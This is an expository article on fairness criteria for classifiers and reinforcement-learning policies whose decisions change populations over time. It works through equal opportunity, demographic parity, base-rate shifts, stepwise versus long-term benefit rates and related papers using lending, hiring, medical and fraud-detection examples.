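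A long-run rate is also of little use if the population never reaches it. In a simulation without a fairness constraint, based on the COMPAS data, Zhang and colleagues tried 125 settings in which jail made people less likely to reoffend. In 29% of them, the reoffending rate kept swinging up and down, because high rates led to more detention, which lowered the rate and so led to less detention.

### Evidence from real populations

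These simulations use real scores, but the researchers made up the dynamics. Nobody followed the borrowers in the TransUnion data to see how a further loan affected them. Most of the results above depend on whether acceptance helps or harms the marginal applicant, so that effect is the most important thing to measure.

Some research on real people supports the idea of a leg-up. Zhang and colleagues cite studies of group lending in which training and good leadership among borrowers improved repayment. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) cites 2007 work by Harry Holzer, who found that affirmative action in hiring had positive long-term effects on minority and low-income communities. This evidence is indirect, because the borrowers received training as well as loans, and affirmative action in hiring does not equalize TPRs. Also, unlike a borrower, a new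 employee who does badly doesn't end up in debt.

A lender could get more direct evidence by comparing the later credit scores of applicants just above its cut-off with those of applicants just below. It has to use credit scores because rejected applicants have no repayment record for the loan. These applicants are nearly alike when they apply, so a later difference in their scores would mostly be due to the loan. But the comparison would measure the loan's effect only near the existing cut-off, and equal opportunity might require a much lower one.

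### When only the base rates change

Populations also change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The main example in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) is a hospital whose model satisfied equalized odds on data from 2019. By 2023, environmental factors have made the disease much more common in one group. The paper proves that the model still satisfies equalized odds if, within each group, the distribution of the model's inputs stays the same among sick people and among healthy people. In symbols, P(X | Y, G) stays fixed while P(Y | G) may change, where X is the model's inputs, Y is whether a person has the disease, and G is their group.

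The TPR is the share of sick people whom the model flags. If the number of sick people doubles but their mix of symptoms stays the same, the model flags twice as many of them, so the TPR doesn't change. Likewise, the FPR, the share of healthy people flagged, doesn't change if the mix of symptoms among healthy people stays the same. Barenstein's correction of the COMPAS data left the error rates almost unchanged for much the same reason.

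A change in base rates can break demographic parity and predictive parity even if error rates stay the same, because the share of people flagged and the positive predictive value both depend on the base rate as well as the error rates.

Suppose the disease affects 10% of both groups in 2019, and the model has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in each. It then satisfies all three criteria. By 2023 the disease affects 20% of group B:

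| | Group A, both years | Group B, 2019 | Group B, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Flagged | 26% | 26% | 32% |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 31% | 50% |

Nobody has touched the model, but there is now a 6-point gap in the share flagged and a 19-point gap in predictive value. Asiaee and Aryan prove that an informative classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change only if the effects on the two groups happen to cancel. When TPR minus FPR is the same in both groups, this means that both base rates must move by the same number of percentage points. (A remark in the paper gives the exception as base rates that change by the same proportion, which contradicts the theorem.)

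The model still needs attention. It misses a fifth of the sick people in each group, and in group B that number has grown from 20 people per thousand to 40. Its probabilities are also out of date. By Bayes' rule, a patient in group B whose score was 30% in 2019 now has a 49% chance of having the disease. But equalized odds is guaranteed only while the hospital keeps deciding whom to flag in the same way. If it corrects the scores and keeps its old cut-off, it will flag more people in group B, both sick and healthy, and equalized odds will no longer hold.

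Asiaee and Aryan's experiments illustrate this conflict. On simulated data, the gap in error rates stayed near 3 points however much the base rates changed, while the gap in the share flagged grew from almost nothing to more than 20 points. They also developed a method that estimates the new base rates without new labels and resets each group's threshold to restore demographic parity. In one test it cut the gap in the share flagged from 10.6 points to 2, but the gap in error rates rose from 3 points to about 15. They also used real data, including COMPAS, but changed the base rates by resampling in a way that kept P(X | Y, G) fixed. The experiments therefore confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real changes in base rates leave P(X | Y, G) fixed.

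### When the qualified people change too

Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption about scores in their model of qualification. It is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' account of lending, in which loans change people's scores. It can also fail when a group's base rate improves. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants who would repay, and the bank approves 80 in each. A jobs programme then enables 50 more applicants in one group to repay, but only 20 of them score above the cut-off because they have short credit histories. The TPR in that group drops to 100 out of 150, or 67%, while the other group's stays at 80%. The bank's unchanged rule now fails equal opportunity because the newly creditworthy applicants are less likely than the earlier ones to score above the cut-off.

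*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) points out that a prediction can itself cause such a change if it prompts someone to prevent the outcome, as the tutors did in the school example. This can create a gap even when both groups get the same access to help. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups would have complications without treatment, and a model flags 80 of them in each group. Doctors treat everyone the model flags, which prevents complications in half of those 80 patients in the first group but only a quarter in the second, perhaps because patients there find it harder to attend appointments. The first group then has 60 patients with complications, of whom the model had flagged 40, or 67%. The second has 80, of whom it had flagged 60, or 75%. The model was equally good at finding patients at risk in both groups, but the recorded TPR is lower in the group that the treatment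 helped more.

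## Defining the criteria for a policy over many steps

A bank that expects its loans to change future applicants can plan for those changes instead of judging each application on its own. Researchers usually model such a bank with a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, an applicant has a state s, such as a credit history, and the bank takes an action a, such as approving or refusing a loan. The action earns the bank a reward and sets the probabilities of the applicant's next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a policy that earns high rewards by trial and error. Equal opportunity can't be applied to policies unchanged, because there is no list of correct actions to count a policy's mistakes against.

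### Decisions without a correct answer

A classifier's decision to approve a loan is correct if the borrower repays, but whether a policy's decision is correct can depend on what the bank does later. Suppose a small starter loan to someone with no credit history loses the bank $100 on average. Half of these borrowers become reliable customers, and the bank can earn $400 from each of them on later loans, which averages $200 per starter loan. Approving the starter loan is therefore right only if the bank will offer the later loans, so the same applicant would have a different label depending on the bank's policy.

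One option is to call an action correct if it leads to the highest long-term reward. Shahin Jabbari and others proposed a similar rule, which forbids an algorithm from preferring an action with a lower long-term reward to one with a higher reward. But Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) point out in *Fairness with Dynamics* that the most rewarding policy always satisfies this rule, so it can't restrain a bank that already maximizes profit. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) add in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* that the reward is usually the company's own. A card company could use such a rule to justify checking customers from one continent more often merely because more fraud comes from there.

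In their hiring simulation, a company builds a team of 100 people, and an applicant counts as qualified if hiring them would improve the team's skills enough. A German speaker might be qualified while the team has no German speakers and unqualified once it has several. An applicant's label therefore depends partly on whom the policy has already hired.

To define equal opportunity for a policy, researchers have to decide who counts as qualified and when to judge it, what counts as a benefit, and how to add up benefits from different steps.

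### Judging qualification at the start

Wen and colleagues judge qualification once, before the bank's first decision. In their lending example, people are qualified if their true chance of repaying is above a fixed cut-off. The benefit to the applicant is separate from the bank's reward, and is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. Later benefits count for less, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If bₜ is the benefit at step t, a policy satisfies equal opportunity when

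(1 − γ) × E[b₀ + γb₁ + γ²b₂ + … | G = g, qualified at the start]

is the same in every group g. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the discounted sum into a weighted average. As with a classifier, equalized odds would add a second equality, for people who start out unqualified.

The discount factor affects what counts as fair. With γ = ½, a loan in the first step has the same weight as loans in all later steps combined, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. The bank could therefore satisfy the definition while giving every qualified member of one group a single loan in the first step, and every qualified member of the other group a loan in every later step.

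A fair policy may also have to use chance, as Wen and colleagues show with an example that has five states. Everyone in group 1 moves from a starting state to one that brings a benefit of 1 at every later step, whatever the decision maker does. Members of group 2 move to a state with no benefit if the decision maker takes action 0, and to a state with a benefit of 2 per step if it takes action 1. With γ = ½, the discounted averages are:

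| | First step | Each later step | Discounted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, either action | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Group 2, action 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group 2, action 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

No fixed choice gives group 2 an average of 0.5, but tossing a fair coin for each member does. The groups are then equal on average, although half of group 2 gets twice as much as anyone in group 1 and the other half gets nothing. The example was written for demographic parity, but it also applies to equal opportunity if everyone starts out qualified.

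If action 1 brought no benefit either, no policy could make the groups equal. This problem doesn't arise in lending, where the benefit depends only on the action, so the bank can always satisfy the criterion by giving everyone the same chance of a loan.

### Finding the best fair policy

It is hard to search for the most profitable fair policy by adjusting its probabilities directly, because they multiply from step to step. If a borrower has a chance p of a first loan and then a chance q of a second, the chance of getting both is pq. Wen and colleagues instead use m(s, a), the discounted share of all decisions in which a person is in state s and the decision maker takes action a. Profit and average benefit are both weighted sums of these shares, so a linear program can find the best ones. It maximizes

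Σ m(s, a) × r(s, a),

where r(s, a) is the bank's reward. One set of constraints makes the shares consistent with how people move between states. For every state s′,

Σₐ m(s′, a) = (1 − γ) × D(s′) + γ × Σ m(s, a) × P(s′ | s, a),

where D(s′) is the share of people who start in s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving there from s after action a. The other set requires that

(1/p_g) × Σ m(s, a) × b(s, a)

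be the same in every group. For equal opportunity, this sum covers only members of group g who started out qualified, and p_g is their share of the starting population. The resulting policy takes action a in state s with probability m(s, a) divided by the sum of m(s, a′) over all actions a′.

The fairness constraint is linear because the bank's decisions can't change p_g, which is fixed at the start. For this to work, the state has to record whether a person started out qualified. The program lets the policy use everything in the state, but a real bank can't see who is truly qualified.

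### Equal rates at every step

Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, judge qualification afresh at each step. If aₜ = 1 is a favourable decision at step t and Yₜ = 1 means that the person is qualified at that time, they require that

P(aₜ = 1 | Yₜ = 1, G = g) be the same in every group, for every t.

This criterion applies ordinary equal opportunity at every step, so a bank can't make up for refusing one group this year by approving more of its members next year.

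The policy here uses only features such as a credit score, which is more realistic but makes planning harder. The bank has to treat people with the same score alike, whether or not they are qualified. The number of qualified people at later steps also depends on the bank's earlier decisions. Both facts put products of unknowns into the constraints, and no known fast method always finds the best answer to problems of this kind. Deng and colleagues use a commercial solver with a limit of five minutes per problem.

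Their algorithm also has to learn how decisions change people, using data from past episodes, each a complete run of steps. It starts with loose fairness limits and tightens them as data accumulate. They prove that the average gap in approval rates shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of episodes, so halving the gap takes about eight times as many episodes. The proof assumes that any state can follow any other, and that the training data include whether each person was qualified, even those the bank refused.

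The researchers tested the algorithm on eight steps of simulated lending, starting from real credit-score distributions for Black and white people. They deliberately made a repaid loan at a given score worth nine times as much to the bank in one group as in the other. At the same reward for the bank, the algorithm left smaller gaps between the groups than a method that only penalized unequal rates. The test shows that the constraints can hold despite such incentives, but it doesn't show how much fairness would cost a real lender.

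Comparing rates at each step also requires qualified people from every group at that step. But many systems decide about one person at a time, and a card company may see transactions from some continents only at certain hours. Cimpean and colleagues therefore compare groups over a window of recent decisions. They warn that equal rates over one window do not guarantee equal rates over shorter or longer periods.

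### Equal totals

Suppose a bank approves 90% of qualified applicants from each group in the first year and 10% in the second, after it runs short of money:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, approved among the qualified | 90 of 100 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Year 2, approved among the qualified | 1 of 10 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Both years | 91 of 110 (83%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |

The bank satisfies the stepwise criterion exactly, yet a qualified applicant from group 1 is almost five times as likely to get a loan. This is Simpson's paradox again, in a more extreme form than in the earlier two-year example. A formula from Deng and colleagues shows where the gap comes from:

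overall TPR of group g = Σₜ (TPR of group g at step t) × (share of the group's qualified applicants who apply at step t).

Stepwise fairness equalizes only the first factor. In the example, 91% of group 1's qualified applicants apply in the generous year, compared with 9% of group 2's. If both groups' qualified applicants were spread over the years in the same way, equal stepwise rates would also give equal totals.

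In *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose a criterion called Equal Long-term Benefit Rate, which compares the totals directly. For equal opportunity, a group's benefit rate is its discounted number of approved qualified applicants divided by its discounted number of qualified applicants. Without discounting, the gap in the example is 65 percentage points. The same kind of ratio can measure other outcomes, such as the share of each site's incidents that inspectors discover.

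They also object to adding up the gaps from separate steps. Suppose 100 people from a group apply at one step and a single person applies at the next. Approving one of the 100 raises that step's approval rate by one percentage point, while approving the single applicant raises the rate from 0 to 100%. A bank that wants to keep the gap at each step small may therefore favour people who happen to apply when few others from their group do. Xu and colleagues call this "temporal discrimination". They say the definition by Wen's team also has this fault, but the objection is weaker there because that definition follows a fixed set of people, so the denominator is the same at every step.

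Totals can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose each group has 100 qualified applicants a year, and the bank approves 90 from group 1 and 10 from group 2 in the first year, then reverses those numbers in the second. Both groups have a total approval rate of 50%, but their rates differ by 80 percentage points each year. If the same people apply both years, the second year partly makes up for the first. If the applicants are different, those refused in the first year gain nothing from later loans to others in their group. Totals are therefore a better measure when people return often, and stepwise rates are better when each person gets one chance.

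### Training a policy to equalize totals

Reinforcement learning methods commonly compare each action with the policy's average behaviour and then make the better actions more likely. This works for a total such as profit, but a benefit rate is one total divided by another. Xu and colleagues solve this by calculating how a small change in the policy affects the ratio. If S is the total number of approved qualified applicants and D the total number of qualified applicants, then approximately

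change in rate = (change in S)/D − (S/D²) × (change in D).

Since S and D are ordinary totals, standard methods can estimate the effect of an action on each. Training then maximizes profit minus a penalty for the squared gap between the groups' rates.

In a lending simulation, applicants arrive one at a time, and a group's scores rise when one of its members repays a loan. The method reduced the gap in long-term true positive rate between groups to 2 points, compared with about 16 for a bank that maximized only profit and more than 8 for two other methods that tried to reduce the gap.

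The formula also shows that the criterion can discourage the bank from helping people become qualified. Suppose S = 40 and D = 100, so the group's rate is 40%. One more approval raises the rate by 1 point, but one more qualified applicant lowers it by 0.4 points. If this group already has the lower rate, helping one of its members become qualified widens the gap unless the bank then approves that person with a probability above 40%.

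### When refusals make people unqualified

The same weakness lets a bank do damage that neither stepwise rates nor totals reveal. Suppose each group starts with 100 qualified people, who apply in both years, and the bank approves half. In group 2, 40 of the 50 people it refuses turn to expensive lenders and are no longer creditworthy a year later:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, approved among the qualified | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
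| No longer qualified after a refusal | 0 | 40 |
| Year 2, approved among the qualified | 50 of 100 | 30 of 60 |
| Both years | 100 of 200 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Loans per person qualified at the start | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Every rate is 50% because the denominator no longer includes the 40 people. The definition by Wen and colleagues still reflects the harm because it includes everyone who was qualified at the start. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion depends only on the ratio, and suggest adding a term to the training objective to discourage policies that leave too few people qualified.

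Judging qualification at the start has the opposite fault, because it leaves out people who become qualified later. In the earlier example, suppose group 2's 100 qualified applicants in the second year are the original 10 plus 90 who are newly qualified, while group 1's ten all come from its original 100. Suppose also that the bank lends only to people who are qualified at the time. Without discounting, people who were qualified at the start receive an average of 0.91 loans in group 1 and 1 loan in group 2. By this criterion, group 2 is slightly favoured, even though the bank turned away 81 of the group's 90 newly qualified applicants.

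A bank that reported the number of qualified people in each group every year, as well as the approval rates, would expose both problems.

### Planning ahead in a loan simulation

Wen and colleagues tested how much it matters whether a bank plans for the effects of its decisions. They based the initial chances of repayment on the credit scores that Hardt's team used, and compared white applicants with Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants combined. The bank never sees a person's true chance of repaying, so it keeps an estimate that rises after a repayment and falls after a default. A refusal also counts as a tenth of a default, since a refused applicant may have to borrow on worse terms. For example, someone with seven repayments and three defaults has an estimated chance of 70%. One refusal lowers it to 69.3%, and fifty in a row lower it to 47%.

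This model has infinitely many states, so the linear program can't solve it. The researchers used a random search that draws many candidate policies and keeps those with the smallest gaps until enough of them meet the fairness limit. From then on, it keeps the most profitable of those that meet the limit. They set the limit at 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Policy | Equal opportunity: gap | Equal opportunity: bank's reward | Demographic parity: gap | Demographic parity: bank's reward |
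|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule, ignores race | 0.37 | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 |
| Fairness rule that ignores dynamics | 0.11 | 10.43 | 0.14 | 10.41 |
| Fairness rule that plans for dynamics | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 | 10.40 |
| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 0 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |

The fairness rule in the second row ignores how loans and refusals change the population. For equal opportunity, this made almost no difference. The rule cut the gap from 0.37 to 0.11, and planning ahead reduced it by only another 0.01. The difference was larger for demographic parity, where the policy that ignored these changes exceeded the limit by 0.04.

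The simulation is also a weak test of what fairness costs. A bank that ignored applicants' histories and gave everyone the same chance of a loan still earned 96% of the maximum, so no fairness rule could have cost the bank more than the remaining 4%.

The researchers chose several important settings by intuition, including the harm done by a refusal and how much the bank knows about each group at the start. They note that estimating real values would require data that follow people over time. With a larger penalty for refusals, planning ahead might have mattered more.

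All of this assumes the bank already knows how its decisions change people. If it doesn't, they suggest giving everyone the same chance of a loan at first, which is fair whatever the dynamics, and switching to a better policy once the bank has enough data. They prove that this works for demographic parity, but the proof requires an enormous number of applicants. With ten states, two actions, ten steps, rewards of at most 1 and an allowed gap of 0.1, their formula gives about 460 billion applicants for 95% confidence, even if the early data cover every state and action equally. Far fewer would probably be enough in practice, but the guarantee wouldn't apply.

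### Tests in hiring and fraud detection

Whether a policy that performs well is also fair depends on the task. In a hiring simulation by Cimpean and colleagues, which draws applicants from Belgian population statistics, policies trained only to build a good team came close to satisfying equal opportunity between men and women. Summed over an episode of up to 1,000 decisions, the gaps in the listed policies came to between 2 and 12, an average of about 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points per decision if the episodes ran to full length. The researchers attribute the strong hiring performance to a close link between an applicant's features and the correct decision. That would also help explain the small gaps, since a policy that makes few mistakes has little room for unequal error rates.

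In the fraud detection simulation, the policy had to decide which card payments to check. Fraud was rare, and it was more common on one continent than on the other. Here, by contrast, policies with nearly the same reward differed widely in how well they satisfied equal opportunity. A company that looked only at the reward could therefore end up with an unfair policy when a much fairer one was available with nearly the same reward. The results also depended strongly on the length of the window over which the researchers measured fairness.

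They also trained policies to balance performance with a group criterion and with individual fairness. They describe the loss of performance as minor, but it seems larger than that in their hiring results. The best possible reward was about 46.5, and every listed policy that balanced performance, demographic parity and individual fairness fell more than 20 short of it. Individual fairness probably caused most of the loss, since policies trained only for performance already had small gaps between groups.

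In these experiments the correct decisions come from the simulators. A real employer could check only the applicants it hired.

### Fair decisions and fair results

The definitions above mostly treat the loan as the benefit, but a loan can help one borrower and ruin another. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish fair actions from fair outcomes, though only for a single decision. They call both "equal opportunity", which is not the term's usual meaning. In their sense, whatever people's group, actions are fair if those with the same recorded features are equally likely to receive them, and outcomes are fair if those with the same features have the same expected result.

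Neither condition involves the label Y. Any rule that doesn't use group membership satisfies the condition on actions, no matter how much its error rates differ between groups, so COMPAS would satisfy it because it doesn't use race.

Fair actions and fair outcomes can be impossible to combine. Suppose a training programme raises the chance of a job from 30% to 60% for men and from 20% to 50% for women with the same features. Women's chances are ten points lower with or without training, so admitting men and women at the same rate always leaves a ten-point gap. Now suppose that women without training have a 35% chance instead of 20%. If the programme admits a third of each group, both have a 40% chance of a job:

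men: ⅓ × 60% + ⅔ × 30% = 40%

women: ⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 35% = 40%

Bian and colleagues prove that a policy can satisfy both conditions only if, for people with any given features, neither group does better under both actions. The policy is then essentially unique, so it can't be adjusted to pursue other goals. In the example, admitting more people would raise everyone's chance of a job but make the outcomes unequal again.

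Their method therefore looks for policies that are as fair as possible on both counts and picks the one with the highest reward. They tried it on data about 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme, with the number of admissions capped. Compared with the policy that maximized later work in start-ups, the chosen policy reduced their index of unequal treatment of men and women from 0.68 to 0.09 and their index of unequal outcomes from 0.12 to 0.06. The expected share of people who went on to work in start-ups fell from 23% to 22%. These figures rely on a model of how each person would have fared with and without admission.

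### Why demographic parity returns

Much of this research focuses on demographic parity, even when equal opportunity would seem to suit the problem better. Wen and colleagues state their main definition, linear program and guarantees for demographic parity, and cover equal opportunity in an appendix. Many of the later experiments by Cimpean and colleagues also train policies for demographic parity.

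The main reason is that demographic parity needs no label. As Cimpean and colleagues note, an auditor can compute it from the group and the action alone, and the decision maker always has a record of its own actions. Equal opportunity also requires knowing who was qualified, even among the people the bank refused. If qualification can change, the bank needs to know who is qualified at every step.

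Demographic parity is also easier to plan for. When a policy follows a fixed population, the denominator is the size of each group, which the bank's decisions don't change. The fairness constraint then stays linear as long as the policy can use the whole state. Under equal opportunity, it stays linear only if the researchers fix qualification at the start, which excludes people who qualify later.

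Demographic parity is convenient, but it allows a decision maker to choose carelessly in one group, and the harm grows over many steps. Cimpean and colleagues describe an employer who hires underqualified women to make the hiring rates equal. Those women's poor results then enter the records, and the employer can use them to justify hiring more men. Unfair decisions in one round therefore affect who looks qualified in the next. To avoid this with equal opportunity, the employer would have to keep finding out which rejected applicants were qualified, while its own decisions change who applies.
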